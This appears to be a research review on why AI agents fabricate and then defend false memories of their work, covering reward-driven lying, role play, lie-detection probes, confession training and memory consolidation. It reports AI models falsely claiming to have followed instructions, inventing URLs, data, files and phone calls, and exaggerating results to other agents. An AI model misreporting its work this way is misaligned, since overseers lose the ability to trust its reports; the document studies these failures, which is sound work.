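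This is consistent with the finding that the bias disappears when the visible answer is labeled as another model's, because the label is also part of the text. In most human writing, people defend their own statements more than other people's, so a model that predicts text well should do the same. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency, but their results fit a learned habit of writing consistent speakers equally well.

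Training can change how often a model stands by its earlier statement. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) put 14 follow-up questions, such as "Are you sure about that?", to models that had been made to give false answers. GPT-3.5 reaffirmed its false answer on more than 80% of questions. A version of GPT-3 trained on single-turn examples reaffirmed 47% of the time, and one trained on two-turn examples reaffirmed every time. But these models had been set up to lie, so they may have been continuing that task. The follow-up questions also offered no evidence against the false answer.

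Writing more text can also undermine an error. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) altered models' internal activity so that they treated their own answer as less likely to be true. Instead of stopping after the answer, the models tended to add related facts, such as a person's birthplace, that they could check the answer against. An agent's next sentence may therefore expose a false memory if something has already cast doubt on that memory, and support it otherwise.

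### Explaining a claim without the reasoning behind it

An agent that has lost its hidden reasoning has to infer its reason for making a claim from the claim itself. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a guessing game. A user asks a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks which number it chose.

If the software always picks the highest-scoring word until that last question, every run of the game is identical up to that point. If it then picks the final word partly at random, the answer may be 7 in one run and 3 in another. The runs can't have held different secret numbers, because they were identical until then. The model chose the number when the user asked about it, even though the answer looks like a memory of an earlier choice. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of reading the answer as a memory "deferred commitment", and adds that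 a model's explanation of an earlier statement may also be something it has just composed.

Hidden reasoning can disappear even when a product stays with one company's models. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, so if a product switches from Fable to Opus partway through a job, Opus continues without it. The reasoning is also tied to everything before it, so if a developer edits an earlier message, perhaps to delete a false claim, the system can reject the request or drop the reasoning that followed.

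An agent that can't see the reasoning behind its earlier claim can sensibly infer that the claim is true and defend it. If its reports are usually accurate, then "I spoke to the supplier on Monday" is decent evidence that it did, and the tool result may have been trimmed from view. The agent is like a new employee reading a predecessor's notes. It makes a mistake if it describes this inference as a memory, or if it still trusts the claim after seeing a complete call list that doesn't include the call.

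In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifteen models to choose the better of two AI responses, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Removing the models' reasons from their first turn, leaving only the choice, significantly raised acceptance of the false account in four models, lowered it in one, and made no difference to six that almost always noticed the error anyway. DeepSeek-R1 showed one of the largest changes, accepting the false account 1.5% of the time when its reasons were included and 51.7% of the time when they were removed.

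These reasons were visible text rather than hidden reasoning, but the principle is similar. Losing them made some models in this experiment easier to mislead about their own past, not more stubborn. Missing reasoning therefore seems to better explain why a model invents an explanation, such as o3's claim of a clipboard fault, than why it flatly refuses to withdraw a claim.

### People who defend choices they never made

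Wu's test comes from research on people. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they preferred. They then used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

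Wu first repeated the experiment with 50 people who were comparing AI responses. Four times per person, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. They missed 91% of the swaps. One person had chosen a response that explained why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The swapped response called Lucifer a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate.

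Most models did better than people. Nine of the fifteen accepted the false account no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. The comparison is unfair, though, because a model can reread the conversation, whereas Wu's participants saw only the swapped response.

When the user instead described the model's choice correctly but pressed it to change its mind, the median model gave up its choice 91.4% of the time. Most models could therefore report what they had chosen and would still abandon it. Yielding is more excusable here than in a dispute over whether a phone call took place, because which of two responses is better is partly a matter of taste. But testing agents with pressure alone can mislead, since an agent that yields may still be able to report what it said correctly.

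People have a related memory bias. They tend to remember an option they chose as having more good features than it had, and one they rejected as having more bad features. In experiments from 2007, Linda Henkel and Mara Mather misled people about which option they had chosen, and their memories then favoured the option they believed they had chosen. Kumaran and colleagues saw something similar when they changed the label on an answer. In both cases, the bias favoured whatever was labelled as one's own. An agent might therefore defend a false entry that another program wrote in its notes, as long as the entry is in the first person, such as "I called the supplier".

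### Retracted information that still has effects

People can also accept a correction and keep using the information it withdrew. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert studied this in 1994 with a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message reported paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later correction reported that the closet had been empty. Many people remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when asked, for example, why there was so much smoke. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It was weaker when the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson.

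The purchasing agent could do the same. It could agree that it never phoned the supplier and apologise when corrected, then answer "Friday" when asked an hour later when the valves will arrive, because the schedule still contains the date from the invented call. A test with questions only about the call would miss this. The arson result suggests that a correction should also account for what the false memory was used to explain, for instance by telling the agent that the Friday date has no source and the supplier has not yet given one.

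The closest tests on models differ from the warehouse study. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gave models questions they could answer correctly, added false information, and told them to correct any they found. The models corrected the false information 48.25% of the time and followed it 31% of the time. Some of the models were very small, and one of them did worse with the instruction than without it.

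*When Generated Information Returns* (2026) fed false claims written by models back to models as source material. Complete false claims became more common in the new text, while explicit endorsement of them became less common. The models often repeated a claim in cautious wording or attributed it to someone else. An agent could similarly change "Supplier contacted Monday" in its notes to "Supplier reportedly contacted Monday". The new wording is more honest, but a later session might still plan as if the call had happened.

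### Counting one claim three times

The following example is invented and the numbers are illustrative. It shows how repetition alone could make a false memory survive good evidence.

Before writing anything, the purchasing agent has reason to think there is a 20% chance that it phoned the supplier, which is odds of 1 to 4. It then mentions the call three times, in a message to the manager, a schedule and a summary. Each time it rereads one of these, it treats the statement as a new and independent report, nine times as likely to appear if the call happened as if it didn't. Then a correction arrives that is 20 times as likely if there was no call. In general, for n statements of strength L and a correction of strength C:

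final odds = starting odds × Lⁿ ÷ C

Here that gives ¼ × 9³ ÷ 20, or about 9 to 1 that the call happened.

| How the agent counts its statements | Belief before the correction | Belief after it |
|---|---|---|
| As three independent reports | 99.5% | 90% |
| As one report | 69% | 10% |
| As no evidence at all | 20% | 1% |

The agent updates correctly on the correction in every row. It goes wrong earlier, when it counts the same claim three times. In this example, it would stay convinced that the call happened even if the manager's evidence were 100 times as likely without a call as with one.

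The middle row applies if the agent could see a tool result when it first wrote about the call and the software has since removed that result. The original statement then gives real information about the call, but the schedule and summary only repeat it. The bottom row applies if the agent invented the call.

An experiment with groups of agents found something like this calculation, though models don't literally carry it out. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), agents arranged meetings through shared message boards, where hostile agents repeatedly and falsely claimed that a participant would be travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim and asked the same agents again. When the agents could see the whole conversation, 58% of their answers were still false. Removing the most important message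 reduced this only to 50%. Removing a larger set of messages, chosen by scoring how much each one supported the false answer, reduced it to 2%, while removing the same number at random reduced it to 41%.

The false claim had several supports, so removing one had little effect. But the repeated claims came from other agents, so the result is about repetition in general, not a model's tendency to stand by its own statements.

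### When somebody else does the repeating

If repetition strengthens a claim, a user should be able to make a model abandon a true belief by repeating a false one. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) describes a test of this by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona, published in *Scientific Reports*. They gave seven models 100 false statements, such as "A square has five sides", and repeated each one 50 times in the same conversation.

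GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 false statements at first, but by the fiftieth repetition it affirmed 18. Across all turns, it affirmed false statements 12.3% of the time, the highest rate among the seven models, compared with 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting a statement. When the user argued with increasing force instead of just repeating the claim, DeepSeek-R1 affirmed it on 22.2% of turns, though some of its replies were sarcastic and hard to classify.

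By the fiftieth turn of these conversations, a model that has held firm has written nearly as many denials as the user has written assertions. The low rates for most models may therefore come partly from the same attachment to earlier answers that leads a model to defend a false memory. The experiment can't separate the effect of that attachment from the model's knowledge that squares have four sides. A better test would hide the model's earlier denials, as Kumaran and colleagues hid first answers.

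Rodriguez's group also presented the models' false answers again in new conversations. Four of the models corrected every one. Those four had made few errors to begin with, and the numbers differed between models, but the result suggests that the old conversation had kept the models from correcting their errors.

A model can also abandon its earlier answer when its peers disagree with it. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small models answer questions and then see answers from six simulated peers, with the model's own first answer still in view. When the peers were split, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, they abandoned 62.9%. Unanimous correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models fixed from 32.7% to 51.5%. This is probably partly because the questions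 a model first got wrong were harder.

Individual models differ widely from the averages. Faced with unanimous peers, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its correct answers and fixed 98.2% of its wrong ones, while Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% and fixed 5.0%. Neither is a good model to correct, since Qwen accepts nearly any correction and Gemma resists nearly all of them. Asking the models to reflect before a final answer made them less likely to change their answers, whether right or wrong, so a manager who tells an agent to think again may make it defend its last answer more firmly.

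These four models are small and date from 2024. The only figures here for 2026 models that contradict a user come from *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a post on the personal blog shubhamg. The blogger asked Claude models about an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld* and correctly said the plot was about Jerry. In 19 of 30 tries (63%), Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly replied that it was about another character, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 2 of 30 (7%). Opus 4.8 also agreed when the blogger stated the false version.

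The improvement is only suggestive, because the test used one question with 30 tries per model and the author reports several mistakes in the automatic grading. The cause was also different, since Opus 4.8 had no earlier statement to defend and its error came from what it had learned in training. An agent could likewise reject a true correction because the false event is more typical, such as a buyer phoning a supplier about a late delivery.

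## Is the agent lying or playing a part?

The explanations so far treat the invented phone call as a mistake, in which the agent loses track of where a sentence came from or gives its own words too much weight. Two rival explanations don't assume a fault in its memory. The agent may be lying, because training has rewarded reports of finished work whether or not the work was done. Or it may be playing a human character, for whom phoning a supplier is normal.

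In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement that the model believes is false. They note that everyday usage usually also requires an intent to deceive. The looser definition in *AI Deception*, a 2025 survey, won't help here. It counts a system as deceptive if it causes false beliefs that benefit the system, so an honest memory error would qualify whenever it made the agent look good.

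The explanations lead to different expectations, although they overlap.

| Evidence | Lying | Playing a human character | Memory error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | May acknowledge that there was no call | May treat the call as part of the character's day | Treats the call as a fact |
| What the agent invents | Events that make its work look better | Ordinary human details, including pointless ones | Events that resemble its routines or notes |
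| Effect of a new role, such as "a program with no phone" | Little, unless the lie stops being useful | The human details disappear | Little |

### Rewards for claims nobody can check

The argument that the agent is lying starts with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader is often another model that receives the final answer but not the hidden reasoning. It may be able to check whether the answer is right, but not whether the model being trained did what its answer describes.

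Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a report of finished work that it believes and r points for an honest report of failure, and takes away c points when it catches an invention. If it believes an invented report with probability p, inventing pays on average when

p − (1 − p)c > r

With r = 0.2 and no penalty, inventing earns a higher average score if the grader accepts more than 20% of inventions. A 1-point penalty for each rejected invention raises that threshold to 60%. But a grader that can't see the event log will accept almost any plausible claim about a phone call, so even that penalty would do little to discourage inventing.

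Many tests of agents score only the final answer, as *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out. An agent that makes up a tool's output therefore gets the same score as one that truthfully reports a failure if both answers are wrong, and a higher score if the made-up output happens to be right.

In a blog post, Halstead and Westover tested OpenAI's reasoning models for the effects of such rewards. They asked the models to factor 6,340,427 by following a short program exactly, then to say whether they had skipped any steps. The number is 1861 × 3407, so the program would try nearly 1,900 divisors before finding a factor. In one published example, o3-mini reached an answer by quick checks, noted in its reasoning that it had skipped steps, and then decided to tell the user that it hadn't.

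Halstead and Westover also compared o1-preview with o1, which OpenAI had trained with an extra stage of reinforcement learning in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Each model had about 30 tries at each of five versions of the request. The totals below are sums of their results.

| | Admitted skipping steps | Falsely claimed to have followed the program | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 60 | 61 | 30 |
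| o1 | 3 | 123 | 24 |

o1-preview made the false claim in 50% of tries and o1 in 98%, excluding the "neither" column, which includes tries lost to usage limits. The reward explanation predicts this difference, although o1 may also have had other extra training.

Another of their predictions had weaker support. They argued that a model should lie more readily when it is confident of its answer, because a false assurance attached to a wrong answer would score badly. Deleting a hint that the number was prime did make o3-mini more truthful. But when they deleted the same hint in the comparison, o1's false claims rose from 26 out of 30 to all 30, and o1-preview's rose from 12 to 15. They also consider that a model may take a request to test thousands of divisors by hand as an invitation to pretend, because the request is so absurd.

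Agents also misreport their work in ordinary use. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, where 22.58% of the episodes of misbehaviour were inaccurate self-reports. This figure is consistent with the reward explanation, but honest errors could also produce it.

Training a model on user approval could make it indifferent to the truth without making it a liar. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that such training raised user satisfaction but also increased vague language and unverified claims. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this indifference is neither honesty nor lying, because the reward depends on the listener's satisfaction and not on truth. An indifferent agent might report a call without treating it as either real or invented. It would probably also withdraw a true report of a call if the manager seemed annoyed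 by it.

### A colleague who works weekends

A language model first learns to continue text by all kinds of writers. Further training teaches it to write as one character, the helpful assistant, but can't specify everything about that character. When a user asks how the assistant reached a conclusion, the model may give the explanation a human expert would give.

In the online debate about o3 in spring 2025, the best example for the view that the model was playing a part was its claim to have spent a weekend or an afternoon reading something. No user would believe this, and it wouldn't please anyone, since most people would rather have the answer in under a minute. A liar would have little reason to make such a claim, but an actor improvising a human character would make it naturally, because a person given the same task could say it truthfully.

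The other side's best reply was that training could have rewarded the claim about the weekend too. If the graders were models that preferred thorough-sounding answers, claims of long human effort might have scored well even though no user would believe them. o3 had also exploited flaws in tests quite openly, and had labelled one method "the cheating way".

In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, the blogger thezvi collected cases in which the fabrication served a clearer purpose. o3 told one user that it had made several phone calls in eight seconds to check on a café's oatmeal. It gave another user a figure for the chances of getting a scholarship and cited private chats and in-person question sessions as support. A third user reported that o3's reasoning included a plan to fabricate an answer to satisfy the user.

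Both explanations can be true in cases like these. Rewards can explain why o3 claimed to have checked at all, and role play can explain why it said it did so by phone. Role play explains the weekend better than lying does, but lying is the better explanation for the plan to fabricate an answer.

Experiments have given evidence that a change of character can lead a model to claim a false past. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three models as they played 275 roles, and found a direction in that activity that separates the ordinary assistant from other characters. They then gave the models professional roles and pushed their activity away from the assistant end. Qwen 3 32B, told that it was a debugger, still gave its name as Qwen before the push. When pushed, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.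 When pushed in the role of an economist, it said it had been born in São Paulo.

The two conditions differed only in the push, so the model could produce that particular falsehood without being rewarded for it. But the push was artificial, and the prompt had already given the model a role. In ordinary conversations about coding, the models stayed close to the assistant end, and a purchasing agent's work is probably more like coding than acting. The models moved away from the assistant end in emotional conversations and when users pressed them about their own nature. Telling Claudius it had no body may therefore have made its confusion worse, though nobody has tested this.

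Role play could also explain why the agent resists correction, because a person who really had made the call would stand by it. If the agent is playing a person, reminding it that it is a program without a phone should work better than telling it that the supplier has no record of the call.

### What the reasoning gives away

Some published model reasoning fits lying very well. According to Futurism's *Scheming AI*, o1-preview responded to a request for references in 2024 by reasoning that it "cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones".

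OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a more recent case. GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew that it had not. When someone challenged this claim, which may have been a lie, the model did not defend it. It looked at the script and found that the supposed result was simply the expected value, typed in.

Such admissions seem to be rare. The AI Village is a public project in which models from several companies work towards shared goals. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published by the project, reports that after running 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours, the organisers had not seen any model state in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then do so, though they had seen many convenient falsehoods. When the charity Heifer International rejected a tool built by one of the Claude agents, Claude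 Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had "validated" it. Over dozens of emails, Claude Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus 4.1's notes, which it saw on every turn, contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim that the tool had been validated.

Confusion over sources could explain how the false version started, and repetition why it lasted, but neither explains why the exaggerations consistently made the tool sound better. Rewards for persuasive writing explain that more easily, whether or not the agents internally represented the claim as false. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented user numbers for a game, its reasoning mentioned only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". This shows what the numbers were for, but not whether the model treated them as real.

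Reasoning that admits a falsehood is much better evidence than reasoning that doesn't mention one. But reading a model's reasoning may become less useful. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called for ways to audit models without relying on their reasoning.

An invented result can also come from the software that runs the agent, without the model lying or playing a part. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 failed runs in which commercial models never received a tool result. In 462 of them, the model had written its request for the tool and its final answer in a single response. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer contained the result the model expected. Qwen2.5-14B called its tools in 61% of runs with this software and 93.5% with a different interface.

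### Can a probe tell a lie from an error?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. If a model represents a statement as false while making it, a probe might detect this even when nothing in the text shows it.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes are false. In one test, two versions of a model denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to pursue that goal, so its denial was a lie and the other's was true. Given one lie and one honest denial at random, the probe would rate the lie as more likely to be a knowing falsehood 99.5% of the time.

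Across eight models with hidden goals, the corresponding figure was above 90% for five, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the last. A much simpler method is to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities of an admission and a denial. This did about as well, with a median of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe.

The probes' training labels pose a problem when the probes are applied to false memories. Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly assume that a model believes whatever the clear evidence in its context says, such as a tool result. By that rule, an agent that reports a call when its context shows an empty call list is lying, even if it overlooked the list. The probe could therefore be detecting a conflict with the context instead of a lie. The hidden-goal test suggests that it detects more than such conflicts, because nothing in the visible text revealed the goal.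 But the test doesn't show that the probe can distinguish an agent that knowingly disregards the list from one that misreads it.

Earlier probes did far worse on models trained to lie than on models instructed to lie. Cooney and colleagues compared detectors on both kinds of model. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 50%.

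| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

A judge that read the hidden reasoning scored 82% on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were evident in that reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their larger probes on seven of these models and got much better results, so the earlier low scores were partly due to the methods of the time.

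Many probes also learn from labels that don't quite mean "lie". Researchers often tell a model to be honest in half the examples and deceptive in the other half, then label each example by its instruction. But models don't always obey. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calculates how often such labels match what the model did:

agreement = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Each d is the share of answers in which the model lies under that instruction. If the model lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 60% when told to deceive, a quarter of the labels are wrong. In that paper's experiments, probes trained this way did not consistently rank real lies above honest answers.

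Sincere falsehoods produce a different result. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared two models that behaved with equal hostility, one deceptively and one as a sincere believer. In the middle layers, a probe flagged the deceptive model 96% of the time and the believer only 21%, below the 33% for an ordinary honest model. That is a failure if the goal is to catch hostile models, but roughly the right result if the goal is to separate lies from errors. A weak probe also misses lies, so a low score alone does little to prove that a model is sincere.

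A low probe score is also consistent with either a memory error or role play. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, but only 2% of its denials to customers on a free plan, with whom it behaved normally. The researchers suggest that the character it played for free customers might be said to "believe" that it had no hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues similarly warn that instructions to play a role can make a model sincerely adopt a false belief.

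If o3 was playing a person with a laptop, a perfect probe might have classed its claims about the laptop as honest. Some of the data used to train probes also mixes lying with acting. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), for example, uses prompts that tell a model to "pretend" to be an honest or deceptive person.

### Training a model to confess

Another approach is to reward the model for admitting its own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to list the instructions it should have followed and report whether it followed them. A separate grader scores this report only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

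On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a percentage of all its answers, including those with nothing to confess, so the model failed to admit a higher share of its misbehaviour. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, gives a fuller breakdown for five tests of hallucination.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
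|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures add up to only 95.3%, so rates calculated from them are approximate. The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed to a hallucination in about 21% of the answers that had none. The 72-point gap shows that its confessions were informative. Still, an agent that deleted every record it confessed to inventing could lose a fair number of true ones.

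OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader. The model's main answers increasingly exploited the grader's flaws, while its confessions became more honest. OpenAI argues that a truthful account is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one. That seems plausible right after an answer, when the evidence is still in the context window. Weeks later, an agent might have only a summary that mentions the call, and the false account would then be easier to produce.

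Confession training can't overcome that problem, because a model can only admit to what it represents as false. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. An agent that reads the false note "Supplier contacted Monday" will honestly list the supplier as contacted.

A successful confession does not prove that the original answer was a lie. It shows that the model could work out the truth when asked, but the model may not have used that information the first time. The request for a formal report might also have led the model to stop playing a part.

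### When a lie becomes an honest report

An agent can report the same false event dishonestly at one time and honestly at another, so "honest" and "dishonest" describe particular statements better than they describe false memories. AI Village's organisers saw how this might happen with o3. When it got stuck setting up a Twitter account, it made up a placeholder name and password. Once its memory was compressed, the fact that they were placeholders could disappear. The organisers checked how often each model invented data and then lost track of the fact that it was fake, and o3 did so much more often than the others.

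A fabricated file can have the same effect. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that could not download a file, so they invented its contents, saved them under the expected name and reported success. If an agent's reasoning shows that it knew the download had failed, its report is a lie. But the agent can quote the file sincerely in a later session, and a perfect lie detector should not flag it. The purchasing agent could likewise lie about the call on Tuesday and sincerely repeat the false claim the following week.

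## How does stored memory make a false event last?

The purchasing agent's invented phone call lasts into the following week only if the agent writes it down, consolidation drops any sign of doubt about it, and a later session acts on the entry. Two small studies from 2026 cover most of these steps, but one has problems serious enough to cast doubt on its most striking result.

### Writing down a wrong account

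*Reflexion* (2023) introduced a way for agents to learn from failure without changing their weights. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The software puts the last three reflections into the context window for the next attempt. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household where an agent might have to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, agents using this method completed 130 of 134 tasks.

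A reflection is a report of the agent's own past, so it can be a false memory. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for false reflections in published logs of Reflexion running on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. The logs cover 134 ALFWorld tasks with up to 15 attempts at each. To find agents that had stopped learning, the researchers calculated a Reflection Repetition Rate:

RRR = near-copies of an earlier reflection ÷ (all reflections − 1)

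A reflection is a near-copy if a text-matching program scores its similarity to any earlier reflection at 0.85 or more out of 1. Suppose an agent writes five reflections, and the second and fourth are near-copies of the first while the third and fifth are new. Two of the four reflections after the first are near-copies, so the agent's RRR is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, the lowest value at which Dixit and colleagues call an agent's memory "frozen".

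Of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection, 16 had frozen memory. Those 16 took 7.6 attempts on average, compared with 1.5 for the rest, and RRR correlated strongly with the number of attempts (0.81). Part of that correlation may be automatic, since each failure adds a reflection that later reflections can resemble.

Dixit and colleagues then checked whether each reflection named the object the task was about. None of the 121 reflections in the 16 frozen tasks did. When the task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The simulation restates the real task at the start of every attempt, so if this result is right, the agent kept a false account of its instructions despite being corrected 14 times in a row.

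Frozen tasks might be hard even without bad memories. To test this, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks, allowing the agent up to ten attempts and wiping its memory before each one. Two tasks, both about examining an object under a lamp, now took one attempt instead of seven and eight. The agent still failed the other 14, so the test gives direct evidence of harm from stored reflections in only two tasks.

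ALFWorld reports only whether the agent passed or failed, so the agent has to guess why. Their remedy is a program that searches the record of a failed attempt for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" and actions the agent kept repeating. The program adds these and the task description to the prompt for the next reflection. The share of reflections naming the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory. The 86% is also less impressive than it looks, because the agent can copy the object's name from the prompt.

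For the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be a program that copies "calls placed on Monday: 0" from the event log into the prompt before the agent writes its summary. Dixit and colleagues tried something similar on programming problems by giving the agent the exact test its code had failed. Average RRR on four frozen problems fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two of them on the first attempt and so wrote no reflections on them. On the other two, RRR rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00.

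### Doubts about the zero

Dixit and colleagues report conflicting figures. They say standard Reflexion solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but their results table lists the tasks as originally taking 2 to 14 attempts each, with 12 taking fewer than ten. These counts average 7.6, the figure the paper gives for attempts needed to solve a frozen task. If the counts are right, the agent with the supposedly false memories solved 12 tasks in under ten attempts, while the agent with the remedy solved 3.

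The same counts undermine the claim that 14 tasks were beyond the agent's ability. The original agent apparently finished ten of them in under ten attempts. Something else must have changed between the old logs and the new runs, perhaps the version of GPT-3.5 or the setup. The two cases of harm are uncertain too, because the researchers did not rerun standard Reflexion on GPT-3.5.

The zero may come from mismatched labels. Dixit and colleagues took the correct object from the name of each task's game file, then searched the reflections for it. If the files and the logs were in different orders, they would have compared reflections about one task with the name of another. Such a mix-up would explain the fourteen consistent reflections about a tomato and a microwave. It would also explain why the problem vanished in new runs, where GPT-4o mini, using ordinary Reflexion on the same tasks, named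 the right object in all 142 reflections.

A mix-up could easily produce no matches. If, for illustration, a wrongly matched task had a 1 in 15 chance of involving the listed object anyway, the chance of no match in 16 tasks would be (14/15)¹⁶, or about 33%. In three tasks, the reflections had the right destination and only the object was wrong, which is some evidence against a mix-up. But ALFWorld reuses a limited set of destinations, so that could be coincidence. Anyone with the logs could settle the matter by reading the task description in each of the 16 runs. If the labels do turn out to be wrong, the no-memory test is also invalid, since it compared new runs of one task with old runs of another.

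Even with correct labels, checking whether a reflection names the right object is a rough test of whether it is true. "I should have opened the drawers first" may be accurate without mentioning the mug, while "I dropped the mug" may be false. A repeated reflection isn't necessarily false either. GPT-4o mini's reflections always named the right object but still had an average RRR of 0.53.

The comparison with other kinds of task is also unreliable because the frozen rates were not all measured the same way. Dixit and colleagues report rates of 32% to 82% where feedback is only pass or fail, and 17% where it names the failed test, but for one set of questions they counted a memory as frozen if the agent never answered correctly. Their explanation that vague feedback leads to invented diagnoses is plausible, but these rates support it only weakly.

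*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared Reflexion with an agent that stores nothing, using three newer models. In ALFWorld, Reflexion raised the success rate from 29% to 47% with Llama 4 Scout, from 70% to 87% with Qwen3-Coder-Next and from 73% to 98% with Gemma 4 31B. A different method, which turns experience into general rules, helped the last two models but cut Llama's success rate from 29% to 7%. These results do not suggest that reflections usually make agents worse, but they show that stored accounts can do serious damage, depending on the model and on what the agent stores.

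*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also provides a small piece of evidence for persistence that doesn't depend on matching labels. It traces individual claims through one run of an agent that keeps a single running summary and rewrites it after every step, so each new version builds on the last. Some wrong claims survived observations that contradicted them, and one came back after the agent had corrected it. Both are forms of entrenchment in a written memory, though a single run can't show how often they happen.

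### Losing the doubt and the source

An agent's memory store can mislead it later even if the agent wrote nothing false. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, that use a language model to turn conversations into standalone facts. In the main experiment, an agent handled requests for access to files and other resources, and could grant a request, deny it or escalate it to a person. The four clearance levels were viewer, editor, admin and owner.

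The most useful part of the study involves no attacker. Early in a conversation, someone mentions that Alice has become an admin, and the talk moves on to other things. Alice later goes back to being a viewer. Kwon compared two versions:

- When the same conversation included the change, both products stored it. The agent then made no wrong grants in 16 decisions with either product.
- When the change happened in a conversation that the store never saw, both products kept the promotion every time. The agent wrongly granted access in 69% of decisions with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

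Those percentages represent 11 and 12 decisions out of 16. Kwon reports that the agent granted every request above Alice's real clearance, so the percentages also depend on the mix of requests.

Alice's promotion was a real event, so this memory is outdated. But if the correction never reaches the store, nothing in the store distinguishes an outdated memory from an invented one. If the manager tells the purchasing agent in a private chat that nobody called the supplier, and the software consolidates only the project channel, the entry about the call will not change. Better wording might have made the agent check before acting, but it could not have added the missing correction to the store.

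Kwon blames consolidation for turning tentative remarks into confident facts. The evidence from mem0 and LangMem is weaker than this claim implies. In a version of the test where somebody plants the false claim, one of the five remarks is "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday". This remark is casual but expresses no doubt, so when the products stored it as a plain fact, they lost the speaker and the setting but no hedge.

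A smaller test of a third product, Zep, is more convincing. Kwon gave it claims about 12 people in several wordings. Zep turned "rumor has it" claims into flat statements of fact in 11 of 12 cases, and it dropped the attribution from claims attributed to somebody in all 12. It never turned a "probably" claim into a flat statement of fact. Zep kept the original messages, so an agent that looked for them could still find the doubt they expressed.

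Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, studied the loss of sources on a much larger scale and with newer models. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a claim directly, while in the other the same claim comes only from a tool or the assistant and the user never adopts it. They ran seven sets of consolidation instructions, most of them adapted from real products, on seven models, for 49 combinations.

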